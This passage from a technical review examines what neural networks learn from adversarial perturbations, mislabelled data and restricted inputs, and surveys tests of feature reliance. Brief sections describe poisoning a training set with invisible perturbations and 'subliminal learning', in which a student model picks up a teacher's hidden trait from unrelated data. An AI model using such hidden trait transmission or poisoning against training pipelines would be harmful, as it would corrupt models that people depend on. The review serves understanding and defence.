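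The new attack also has a side effect that makes the scores of 2.5% and 2.8% hard to interpret. Its second term rewards any change that makes the ten other networks more certain of the original class, so a relabelled dog may contain extra dog features. With fixed targets, these extra features strengthen the link between dogs and the shifted label, which could hide anything the network learned about the target.

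Crawford and colleagues used the same kind of attack, with four other networks instead of ten, to make one dataset with fixed target classes and one with random targets. A network trained on the fixed version scored 7.8%, and one trained on the random version scored 11.3%. The random version is the better test here because the original class doesn't predict the target, so features of the original class wouldn't compete with any usable features of the target. The network trained on it still barely beat chance.

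They also found that they could tell the two kinds of perturbation apart with little computation, by applying the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes from training. After standard attacks, the attacked network still gave 95.1% of the changed images the target label. After the non-transferable attack, it gave only 3.9% the target label and 85.7% their original label. A perturbation that stops working when the image shifts by a few pixels is unlikely to be a feature of the target class.

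An attacker could also use useful perturbations to corrupt a training set. If the attacker perturbs each image towards the next class but leaves the correct label in place, a network will learn, for example, to connect faint cat features with the label "bird". Nakkiran points out that, by the symmetry of the labels, the original 43.7% also applies here. An attacker who could invisibly change every CIFAR-10 training image could therefore make the trained network give the shifted label that often, calling cats birds and dogs deer. A person checking the training set would find nothing mislabelled.

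### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training set. He then kept only the 18,768 images it had mislabelled and trained a new ResNet-18 on them with those wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the original test set.

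His explanation is distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of a trained one. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they aren't random and carry some information about what that network learned about the classes. In his view, training on relabelled adversarial images is another example of distillation, and this kind of learning doesn't require the perturbations.

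The source network's labels can carry information about things the images don't show. Wallace trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, with 99.1% accuracy, and had it label Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes. A dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on these labelled pictures recognised 91.04% of the MNIST digits. When he adjusted the pictures' brightness and contrast to match the digits, this rose to 94.5%.

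This is an extreme case of the leakage that can occur whenever a trained network helps build a dataset. The 91.04% is not evidence that pictures of clothes contain digits.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is much the same as their own explanation. Networks of other designs also learned from their relabelled images, so the images can't simply be passing on the first network's weights. The images must be passing on features that are useful on real photographs, or the second network would fail the test. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the half-trained network in the first of these experiments had learned to connect green backgrounds with frogs. It would then label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network could learn the same connection from that mistake.

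They add that distillation alone can't explain why networks can learn the true classes from some perturbations but not others. In Nakkiran's datasets, too, the attacked network gives nearly every image its assigned label, yet a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes. So besides having labels that come from a trained network, the images must contain something that leads other networks to the same answer.

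The reply is persuasive on this point, and the two readings are compatible. Distillation describes how the information gets into the dataset, and the claim about non-robust features describes what that information is. But the 49.7% is not evidence for non-robust features, because an ordinary mistake can rest on a robust feature, such as a green background, which is visible and hard to erase with a small perturbation. The adversarial version can provide evidence about non-robust features only because it limits the size of the perturbation.

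### Why a network can learn from perturbations

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. Suppose its weights are the sum of its n training images, each multiplied by its label:

w = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The perturbation of length ε that pushes an image furthest towards the target t is εt·w/‖w‖. It is a faint copy of the weights themselves, added or subtracted according to the target. Now train a second classifier in the same way on the perturbed images and their new labels. Because tᵢ² = 1, its weights are

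w′ = Σ tᵢxᵢ + nε·w/‖w‖.

With random targets, the images in the first sum largely cancel, so its length grows only with the square root of n. The second term grows in proportion to n, because every image contributes the same faint pattern. If the images have length 15 and ε is 0.5, the two terms are equally large at n = (15/0.5)² = 900. As n increases beyond that, the perturbations dominate and the direction of w′ approaches that of w. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far more than the 900 in this example.

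With fixed targets, tᵢ = −yᵢ, so the first sum is exactly −w, and

w′ = n(ε − ‖w‖/n)·w/‖w‖.

The second classifier gives the right answers only if ε is greater than ‖w‖/n, the average amount by which the images lie on the correct side along the direction w. An attack of length ε can reverse the feature on average exactly when ε exceeds this amount. So in this simple case, the second classifier learns the true labels if the feature is non-robust and the shifted labels if it is robust, and the fixed version is meant to distinguish these two cases.

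The same example shows why the dispute over distillation is partly about terminology. A linear classifier's only feature is its weight vector, so a dataset that contains the feature also contains the weights.

Real networks are not linear, and their perturbations differ from image to image. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) analyse networks with one hidden layer of units between the input and the output. They assume that the training images are mutually orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives zero. Under some further conditions, a network trained on perturbations has the same decision boundary as one trained on the original data, except in certain regions. Even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for a network to learn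 from.

Photographs are far from orthogonal, since most have much in common. A second paper from the same year, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drops the orthogonality assumption, and its results hold for any data distribution. Kumano and colleagues require a wide hidden layer and limit the proof to two classes and to networks whose last layer stays fixed during training. In this setting, they prove that perturbations contain enough class-specific features for a new network to generalise, and that its predictions match those of a network trained on correctly labelled clean images.

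These theorems make the result much less mysterious, but they can't predict its size. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 were deep, distinguished ten classes and were trained in every layer. Their predictions did not match those of ordinary networks, since with random targets they recovered only 62% of the above-chance accuracy. The theorems also don't apply to perturbations chosen to fool only one network, from which a new network learns almost nothing.

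Some researchers have since studied the question in images outside standard photograph collections. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title, and also trains models adversarially to measure how well they perform as they rely less on non-robust features.

### A parallel in subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described another case of a network learning from data that seem unrelated to the task, which they called subliminal learning. Their main experiments used language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure as follows. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a second model, the student, on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats, and the student sometimes picks up the obsession.

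They also ran a version with a small image classifier, which is closer to the experiments above. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) summarises it. The teacher learned to classify MNIST digits using ten outputs, one per digit, and also had three auxiliary outputs. The student trained only to reproduce the auxiliary outputs, yet it classified more than 50% of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with about 10% by chance.

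As with the labelled clothes, the training targets came from a network already trained on the task, and they carried more information about it than is apparent from looking at them. But the student's score doesn't show that the three outputs contain features of digits. Ilyas and colleagues had further evidence that their relabelled images contained features, because networks with other architectures also learned from them. Without a similar check, we can't rule out that the student succeeded because its weights came to resemble the teacher's.

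Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect in language models to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. LoRA can't fully explain the digit classifier's result, because *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reproduced that result by training all the weights.

The latter paper proposes that, in language models, the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in its internal activity. To test this on the digit classifier, the researchers froze the student's weights and trained only its biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input. Accuracy stayed near 10%, so they leave the image case unexplained. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) proposes that, throughout training, the steps that bring the student closer to the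 teacher's auxiliary outputs also move it partly in a direction that improves its digit classification.

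## Testing whether the ordinary classifier relies on the feature

Most of the experiments so far involved training a new network, such as the student that learned digits from its teacher's auxiliary outputs. The new network's accuracy shows what it could learn from its training data, but not what an ordinary classifier learned from complete data. We can see why with a small calculation.

Suppose half the examples have the label "yes" and half "no". Feature A matches the label 95% of the time and feature B 90%, and their errors are independent. The features agree on 86% of examples and point to different labels on the other 14%. When they disagree, A is right about twice as often as B (on 9.5% of all examples, against 4.5%), so the best classifier always predicts the label A points to. A restricted classifier given only B would score 90%, even though the best classifier's answers don't depend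 on B.

B still carries some information, since A is right 99.4% of the time when B agrees with it and 68% of the time when B doesn't. A classifier that outputs probabilities could use B to adjust its confidence without changing any of its labels, so a test of reliance should record probabilities as well as labels.

The result also depends on what else is in the input. Suppose the input also contains a feature C that is as accurate as B, and its errors are independent of A's and B's. When B and C agree with each other and disagree with A, they are right about four times as often as A, so the best classifier now goes with the majority and scores 98.1%. B's own accuracy is still 90%, but it now affects some of the answers. A classifier can also rely on a feature that doesn't predict the label alone, as it does with each digit in the exclusive-or example.

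### Explaining the data or explaining the model

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, draw the same distinction for Shapley values, a popular way to divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. The researcher reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the model's expected output, and averages over all possible orders. If v(S) is the expected output when the features in S are known, the credit for feature i is

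φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)],

where S contains the features that come before i in the order.

The dispute is over how to treat the unknown features. The observational version, v(S) = E[f(x) | S], gives them values that are plausible given the known ones. The interventional version, v(S) = E[f(x) | do(S)], sets the known features and draws the others independently of them. In the example with two features, suppose the classifier always follows A. Learning that B is "yes" raises the chance of a "yes" prediction from 50% to 86%, because A usually matches B. Setting B to "yes" and drawing A separately leaves the chance at 50%. The observational version therefore credits B only because B is correlated with A.

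Chen and colleagues found the same thing in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input. The interventional version gave it no credit, but the observational version did, because body mass index is correlated with the model's inputs.

They argue that interventional and observational Shapley values suit different purposes. To see which would help loan applicants more, they trained a model on loan records and replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with average values, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more, because it picked features that the model used. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking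 recovered more of the 40, because a sparse model may use only one of several correlated genes. This makes it more useful to a biologist who wants to find them all.

A restricted classifier's accuracy measures how well the feature predicts the label in the data, whereas reliance is a property of the ordinary classifier. Covert and colleagues define a model-based measure of predictive power that fills in the missing features with values plausible given the known ones. A feature that the classifier never uses can score above zero on this measure, because it can inform the values filled in for features the classifier does use. A positive score for one feature alone therefore doesn't establish reliance.

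The interventional version also has a problem, because drawing features separately can create impossible inputs, such as a tall adult who weighs ten kilograms. A model's output on those inputs may be weak evidence of how it classifies real people. The tests of reliance on images and text described below have the same problem.

### Which of several useful features does a network learn?

The calculation above is for the best possible classifier. Real networks may not weigh features by how well they predict the label. Researchers have tested this with artificial data in which they know every feature.

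*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it as well as possible. The simplest feature in the paper is a number that is positive for one label and negative for the other, so one cut separates the labels. In a "5-slab" feature, the two labels alternate over five ranges, so separating them takes four cuts. One of the paper's datasets has 50 numbers per example, one of the simplest kind and 49 of the 5-slab kind, and each is enough to predict the label perfectly.

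The test replaces a set of features S in each test example with values from another example chosen at random. The new values are individually realistic but don't predict the label. If accuracy falls to 50% when S is randomised and doesn't change when everything else is randomised, the network relies only on S.

The networks relied only on the simple feature. Randomising it reduced their performance to chance, and randomising the 49 others together had no effect. Networks learn 5-slab features quickly when no simpler feature is available, so keep-only training would have shown that those features were sufficient. On images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, the networks likewise relied only on the digit.

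Shah and colleagues then reduced the best accuracy possible from the simple feature alone to 95%, while each complex feature still allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and ignored the more predictive complex ones, whereas the best classifier in the opening example ignores the less predictive feature.

These datasets are extreme because their features separate neatly and differ greatly in simplicity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because features are easier to define there. They define the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer and show that it occurs in them, but this doesn't establish how strong it is in deep networks trained on photographs.

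Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a milder preference. Their inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the last 16 contained a hard one based on an exclusive-or. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy feature's accuracy. They tested reliance on each feature by making the other unpredictive in the test data. When the easy feature was a poor guide, the network relied on the hard one, but by the time the easy feature's accuracy reached 80%, the network preferred it. The training set had only 256 examples, so more data might have changed where the preference switched.

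They also trained image networks on pictures in which two properties predicted the label perfectly, then tested how well a linear classifier could read each property from the networks' internal activity. Colour was easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. The order was the same in untrained networks, which suggests a way to guess what a network will learn before training it. But being able to read a property from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. The finding that shape is easier to read than texture also applies only to these drawings, and different shapes and textures might reverse it.

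Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity, ρ, is how often the feature alone gives the right label. Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its predictivity would justify, such as a larger numerical range or more pixels in an image. They define

shortcut bias = (reliance of the trained network) − (reliance of the best classifier),

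where reliance is how closely the answers follow the more available feature minus how closely they follow the other. Subtracting the second term matters because even the best classifier may make some use of a shortcut.

When both features were right 90% of the time, nonlinear networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred a less predictive feature. The bias grew with the depth of the network and was small in linear models. For a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a standard kind that outputs zero for negative inputs), the researchers derive a simple rule. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if

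a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a is a feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this rule the second feature wins if its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the first. The derivation uses several approximations and predicts only which feature gets more weight. It can't predict how much more.

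They found a similar bias in photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell water birds from land birds in images where the bird's appearance matched the label 99% of the time and the background matched it less reliably. Making the background more predictive in the training images raised accuracy on test images where bird and background agreed, and lowered it on those where they didn't. These changes were much larger than they would be for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on the mismatched images.

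Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in a trained network than in artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises as its correlation with the label increases. When a dataset contains several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later than the others.

Neither a high keep-only score nor a ranking of several such scores can predict which feature an ordinary network will use, so the network has to be tested directly.

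### Do language models ignore the premise?

Hypothesis-only classifiers do well on SNLI, so many researchers doubted that models trained on it could reason about both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on RoBERTa, which scored 70% when trained and tested on the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences.

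They picked test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain giveaway words. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis as it was. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, so the correct label is contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label is entailment. A second person labelled the edited pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the two people agreed well.

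There were 50 examples for each change of label. The full-input model's accuracy on them was:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. A model that ignored the premise would have given the same answer before and after the edit, so if it had been right about the originals, it would have got nearly all the edited examples wrong. A bag-of-words model given both sentences scored only 16%. The researchers got similar results, 75% and 76%, on a related task in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

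This is good evidence that RoBERTa used the premise, though it may still have relied on a shortcut for some labels. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the model as consistently above 70%, but the figure for neutral examples changed to entailment was 42%. With 50 examples the margin of error is about 14 points, so the result is unlikely to be chance. One plausible reason is that SNLI's neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details, and the model may have taken these as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed them.

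Rewriting premises by hand limits the number of examples. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* introduces an automatic version. The researchers take pairs that the model classified as entailment or contradiction, replace each premise with one from another random example, and count how often the prediction changes. Two unrelated sentences should nearly always be neutral, so an unchanged prediction suggests that the model ignored the premise. The researchers prefer this to deleting the premise because a model trained on pairs may behave oddly when given a single sentence.

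The results depended mainly on the dataset. Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases, while models trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, did so in 97% to 100%. The partial-input scores seem to fit this difference, but not the reading comprehension results. The best hypothesis-only model beat guessing by 26 points on MultiNLI and by only about 10 on RTE. On reading comprehension, partial-input models beat guessing by 32 to 71 points, yet full-input models still changed their answer more than 95% of the time.

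Training can also change how much a model relies on a feature without changing its accuracy on the ordinary test. The researchers added mismatched pairs labeled "neutral" to the MultiNLI training data. The language model T5-large scored 89.3% on the ordinary test with and without this addition, but the share of answers that changed with the premise rose from 71.5% to 99.7%.

The swap would not catch a model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences share many words, because random pairs share few. The test also works only if unrelated sentences are neutral, and the researchers left out SNLI because this was true of only 70% of the random pairs they checked. SNLI's sentences describe photographs, so two random ones often both mention a man or a woman, and readers tend to assume it is the same person.

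### Suppression, conflict and agreement

These experiments suggest three tests that a researcher can add to keep-only training. All three use the ordinary classifier without further training.

Four precautions make the loss of accuracy in a suppression test easier to interpret:

- Use several strengths. A loss that grows steadily with the strength is more convincing than a single figure.
- Apply a control operation that does similar damage to something else, such as a mask of the same shape in a random place.
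- Retrain a network on the altered images. Whatever accuracy retraining recovers wasn't lost for lack of information.
- If two features may duplicate each other, suppress them separately and then together. A classifier that can use either may lose nothing until both are gone.

The last precaution also applies when the loss is small. A small loss shows that the classifier can do nearly as well on those images without the feature, but it may still have been using the feature when it was present.

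In a cue-conflict test, the researcher makes inputs in which two features suggest different labels, and counts how often the classifier's answer follows each. The mismatched birds and the rewritten premises are both examples. The count should include answers that follow neither feature, because a classifier that mostly gives such answers has shown no clear preference. The researcher should also check that the classifier recognises each feature about equally well when it appears alone. If one is faint and the other fills the picture, the result may only reflect their relative strength.

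When two features conflict, the classifier's answer shows which one it follows, but a feature it never follows in a conflict can still affect other answers. With the three features above, the classifier follows A over B whenever C is absent or doubtful, but B changes some of the answers when C supports it.

The agreement test uses the restricted classifier again. If the ordinary classifier relies on the feature, the two should tend to be right and wrong about the same images. Raw agreement is misleading because two accurate classifiers agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If the ordinary classifier is right 90% of the time and the restricted one 60%, the agreement expected by chance is

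(0.90 × 0.60) + (0.10 × 0.40) = 0.58.

Cohen's kappa, which Srikanth and Rudinger used to compare their human labellers, corrects for this. If the two classifiers agree on 70% of the images,

kappa = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29.

A kappa of 0.29 is the highest possible here, although it looks weak on the usual scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two classifiers can both be right on at most 60% of the images and both be wrong on at most 10%, so they can agree on at most 70%. They reach that maximum in this example because the restricted classifier misclassifies every image that the ordinary one does. Reports of kappa should therefore include the maximum that the two accuracies allow.

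Agreement is still only indirect evidence that the ordinary classifier relies on the feature, because any two networks tend to fail on the same blurred or mislabelled photographs, whatever features they use. A fair control is a second restricted classifier with similar accuracy, trained on a different feature. Comparing the wrong answers also helps, since two networks calling the same ship an airplane is more informative than both merely being wrong about it. In the example with features A and B, a classifier that follows A and one that follows B agree 86% of the time, exactly as chance predicts, so kappa is 0.

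### The dispute over texture

Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known cue-conflict test in 2018. They used style transfer to give an object of one class the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classified these images by texture, while people usually went by shape. Many researchers concluded that such networks have a texture bias.

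Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the method. First, the transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of contour. Second, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole image receives much more of it for the texture class. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to look for shapes. Burgert and colleagues also argue that a conflict measures preference, and that a network might prefer a feature in a conflict without depending on it in ordinary photographs.

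Their alternative is a suppression test on 800 photographs in sixteen categories. The table gives the share of accuracy that people and networks kept when the researchers suppressed each feature:

| | Global shape (3-by-3 shuffle) | Local shape (6-by-6 shuffle) | Texture (bilateral filter) | Colour (greyscale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
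| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two ResNet-50 rows show that the training method strongly affects the results. However, modern training often includes masking out parts of images, which may have prepared the network for shuffled tiles.

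The pattern also varied with the subject of the images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial photographs depended more on texture. Claims about what networks rely on therefore need to specify the training data.

The comparison between 80% and 28% is less reliable than either figure alone. The bilateral filter left about half the texture by the researchers' measures, while the shuffle destroyed most of the shape and added seams. BagNets can classify most ImageNet photographs from 33-by-33-pixel patches, slightly smaller than the shuffled tiles, so the shuffled images probably still contained plenty of information about the label. Some of the ResNet's drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar seams.

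Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, published in July, make a related objection. A large loss of accuracy can mean that the network relies heavily on the feature, or that the operation removed more of the information that distinguishes the categories. To compare operations fairly, they estimate this damage without using the networks under test:

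1. Describe each unaltered photograph by a long list of wavelet coefficients, which record how strong the detail of various sizes is at each position.
2. Use the unaltered photographs to find up to 15 directions that best separate the sixteen categories.
3. Place the altered photographs in the same space.
4. Compute J = S_B / S_W for each set, where S_B is the spread between the category averages and S_W is the spread of the images around their own category's average.

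The Semantic Degradation Index is then

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean.

If J falls from 2.0 to 0.5, for example, the SDI is 0.75. An SDI of zero means the categories are as well separated as before.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. When the two operations had similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape under the operations they tested.

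Matching the damage is a clear improvement, but it may not be what reversed the result. Jiang and colleagues also report accuracy at one fixed setting of each operation, before any matching:

| Network | Accuracy kept under blur | Accuracy kept under distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
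| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

Blur already did more harm than distortion to four of the five. Burgert and colleagues had used a bilateral filter and shuffled tiles, so much of the disagreement may come from using different operations. Measuring the SDI of those two operations and comparing them at matched strengths would show how much of the disagreement comes from the matching.

The index also depends on its handcrafted features. Using them avoids a circular argument, since features from a trained network would build that network's biases into the measure of damage. But wavelet coefficients tied to positions can change a lot when part of an object moves, even if a network still recognises the object easily. The index may therefore overestimate the damage from distortion. If so, the distorted images would hold more usable information than the blurred ones at the same SDI, and networks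 would seem to rely on texture more than they do.

Another weakness is that the researchers fitted the space to the same 800 photographs they then altered. With up to 512 components and only 50 photographs per category, the fit may separate the categories far better than it would in new photographs, so even a harmless change could raise the SDI. Jiang and colleagues report similar trends with three other measures of separation, but changing the formula doesn't fix a problem with the features or the fit. A simple check would be to compute the SDI of new, unaltered photographs.

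Restricted training is another way to match the damage done by blurring and distortion. A researcher could train some new networks on blurred images and others on distorted images, find strengths at which both lose the same amount of accuracy, and then test the ordinary network at those strengths. This measures the remaining information by how much a network can learn from it. However, one operation could still hurt the ordinary network more because the images it produces are less familiar.

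The evidence so far suggests that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet use both texture and shape, and that they tend to follow texture in the images that Geirhos and colleagues made. In ordinary photographs, the feature they appear to rely on more depends on how researchers suppress each one.

### Reading the results together

The table below assumes that the restricted dataset has passed its leakage checks. A loss is "large" if it is clearly greater than the loss from a control operation that does similar damage. Where the table suggests reliance, the evidence is stronger if the restricted classifier agrees with the ordinary one much more than a control classifier of similar accuracy does.

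| Keep-only accuracy | Loss under suppression | Winner in a cue conflict | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above chance | Large | This feature | The ordinary classifier relies on the feature and gives it more weight than the competing one. |
| Well above chance | Large | The other feature | The classifier relies on the feature in ordinary inputs, but the other one overrides it when they disagree. |
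| Well above chance | Small | This feature | The classifier can use the feature, but others make up for its loss. The feature may also be stronger in the conflict images than in ordinary ones. |
| Well above chance | Small | The other feature | The feature is sufficient, but there is little sign of reliance, as with feature B in the opening example. |
| Near chance | Large | This feature | The restricted classifier may have failed to learn a usable feature, or the conflict images may contain other cues. Retune the training and check the images. |
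| Near chance | Large | The other feature, or neither | The feature may matter only in combination with others, or the suppression may have damaged something else. |
| Near chance | Small | This feature | The results conflict. Check whether the suppression was too weak and whether the conflict images contain other cues. |
| Near chance | Small | The other feature, or neither | There is no evidence of sufficiency or reliance, though a stronger suppression or a different network could still reveal some. |

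## Judging whether the isolated feature is meaningful to people

The direct way to find out whether people can recognise an isolated feature is to show them the restricted inputs, have them choose from the same labels as the restricted classifier, and compare their accuracy with the classifier's. Keep-only training, suppression and cue conflict don't test this, because they measure what a network does with the feature.

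### What a fair test needs

People's accuracy needs the same correction for chance as a network's, with their own accuracy on complete images as the baseline.

People can score low because of the test conditions even when the feature is visible to them. Burgert and colleagues, for example, showed each image for 200 milliseconds. A brief view is a reasonable way to compare people's first impressions with a network's single pass through an image. But readers can study an explanation for as long as they like, so unlimited viewing time is better for judging whether a feature could be part of one.

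A network receives pixel values as numbers and can use differences too faint to see on a screen. People should therefore also see high-pass images with the contrast raised, since multiplying every image by the same factor adds no information about the label. Networks can be sensitive to scaling too. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) tested 76 networks on photographs reduced to 20% of their original contrast. Without the standard adjustment of pixel values for these networks, only 20 got more than half of the noise-free images right.

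Practice is the hardest condition to equalise between people and classifiers. A restricted classifier learns from thousands of labelled restricted images, while people usually see none before the test. Subramanian and colleagues gave participants 50 practice trials with feedback, which is more than most studies give but still far fewer than a network gets.

People can also see a feature perfectly well without knowing what it indicates. Anyone can count the words in an SNLI hypothesis, but few would guess that a long one is more likely to be neutral. Anyone can hear that a recording starts abruptly, and only someone who knows how developers prepare speech data would take it as a sign of a fake. Three tests can separate these cases:

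1. Show people an image with the feature and the same image without it, and ask whether they differ.
2. Ask them to label restricted images without any practice.
3. Teach them with labelled examples and feedback, then ask them to label new restricted images.

People who pass the first and third tests but fail the second can see the feature and learn what it indicates, so they failed only because they were unfamiliar with it. For people who pass only the first, the pattern may be too complicated to learn, or they may need more practice.

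### Fifty pixels out of a thousand

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained networks on restricted images and also tested people on them, which few experiments have done. They started with a network trained on complete CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its own prediction, until only 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were left. They then trained new networks on these reduced images and, as a control, trained others on a random 5% of the pixels.

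| Training images | Test images | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Complete | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Four people then tried to classify 100 of the images, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels, the people averaged 19.2% accuracy. People score roughly 94% on complete CIFAR-10 images, so they kept about 11% of their above-chance accuracy, while the retrained networks kept almost all of theirs. Carter and colleagues suggest that people beat chance by using colour, since a few blue pixels make a ship or an airplane more likely.

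Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are real statistical patterns in CIFAR-10 that mean nothing to people. The evidence that they mean nothing to people without practice is good, although only four people took part. The claim that the patterns are really in CIFAR-10 is doubtful, because a trained network chose the pixels, and their positions can reveal what it predicted, as with Rong and colleagues' masks. Carter and colleagues tried to avoid adding information by selecting pixels for the predicted class instead of the true one, but the two matched more than 92% of the time. Randomly chosen pixels supported only about 50% accuracy, which is a safer estimate of how well a network can classify images from a twentieth of their pixels.

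The researchers also found that pixels selected with one network design worked for training another, and took this as evidence that the pixels weren't specific to one model. But any network can learn to use a mask's shape, so this doesn't rule out leakage. Training a network on the black-and-white masks alone would measure the leakage.

Their results for other networks change the comparison with people. One ResNet-18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, also trained on complete images, scored only 25.8% on the same pixels. A ResNet-20 scored 29.2% and a VGG-16 scored 27.5%. Networks that were neither used to select these pixels nor trained on them were therefore not much better than the four people. The people were given no training images, so the gap between their 19% and the first network's 95% combines a difference in perception with a difference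 in practice.

The same method can also select features that people understand. On ImageNet, about 9% of the image was enough on average for a network to be 90% confident. The pixels selected for one photograph of a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a pizza followed the plate and the table. The masked images look like nonsense, but the bamboo shortcut is easy to understand once someone has pointed it out.

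### Race in filtered X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans. On the MIMIC-CXR collection, the AUC was about 0.98 for Asian, Black and white patients, where guessing gives 0.5. When networks were tested on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data, the AUCs were still between 0.91 and 0.98.

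The researchers then filtered the X-rays and trained new networks on each version. Low-pass filtering reduced performance a lot only at a diameter of about 10, when the images were badly blurred. With high-pass filtering, performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100, although the images no longer showed any visible anatomy. (A caption in the preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, states that "diameter" refers to the radius of the mask, so the exact cut-offs are uncertain.)

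Gichoya and colleagues write that it wasn't clear to the radiologists and other co-authors that the filtered image was an X-ray at all. This remark isn't a recognition test, because it comes with no number of readers, label choices or score. It is also about recognising an X-ray, whereas the networks had to recognise race.

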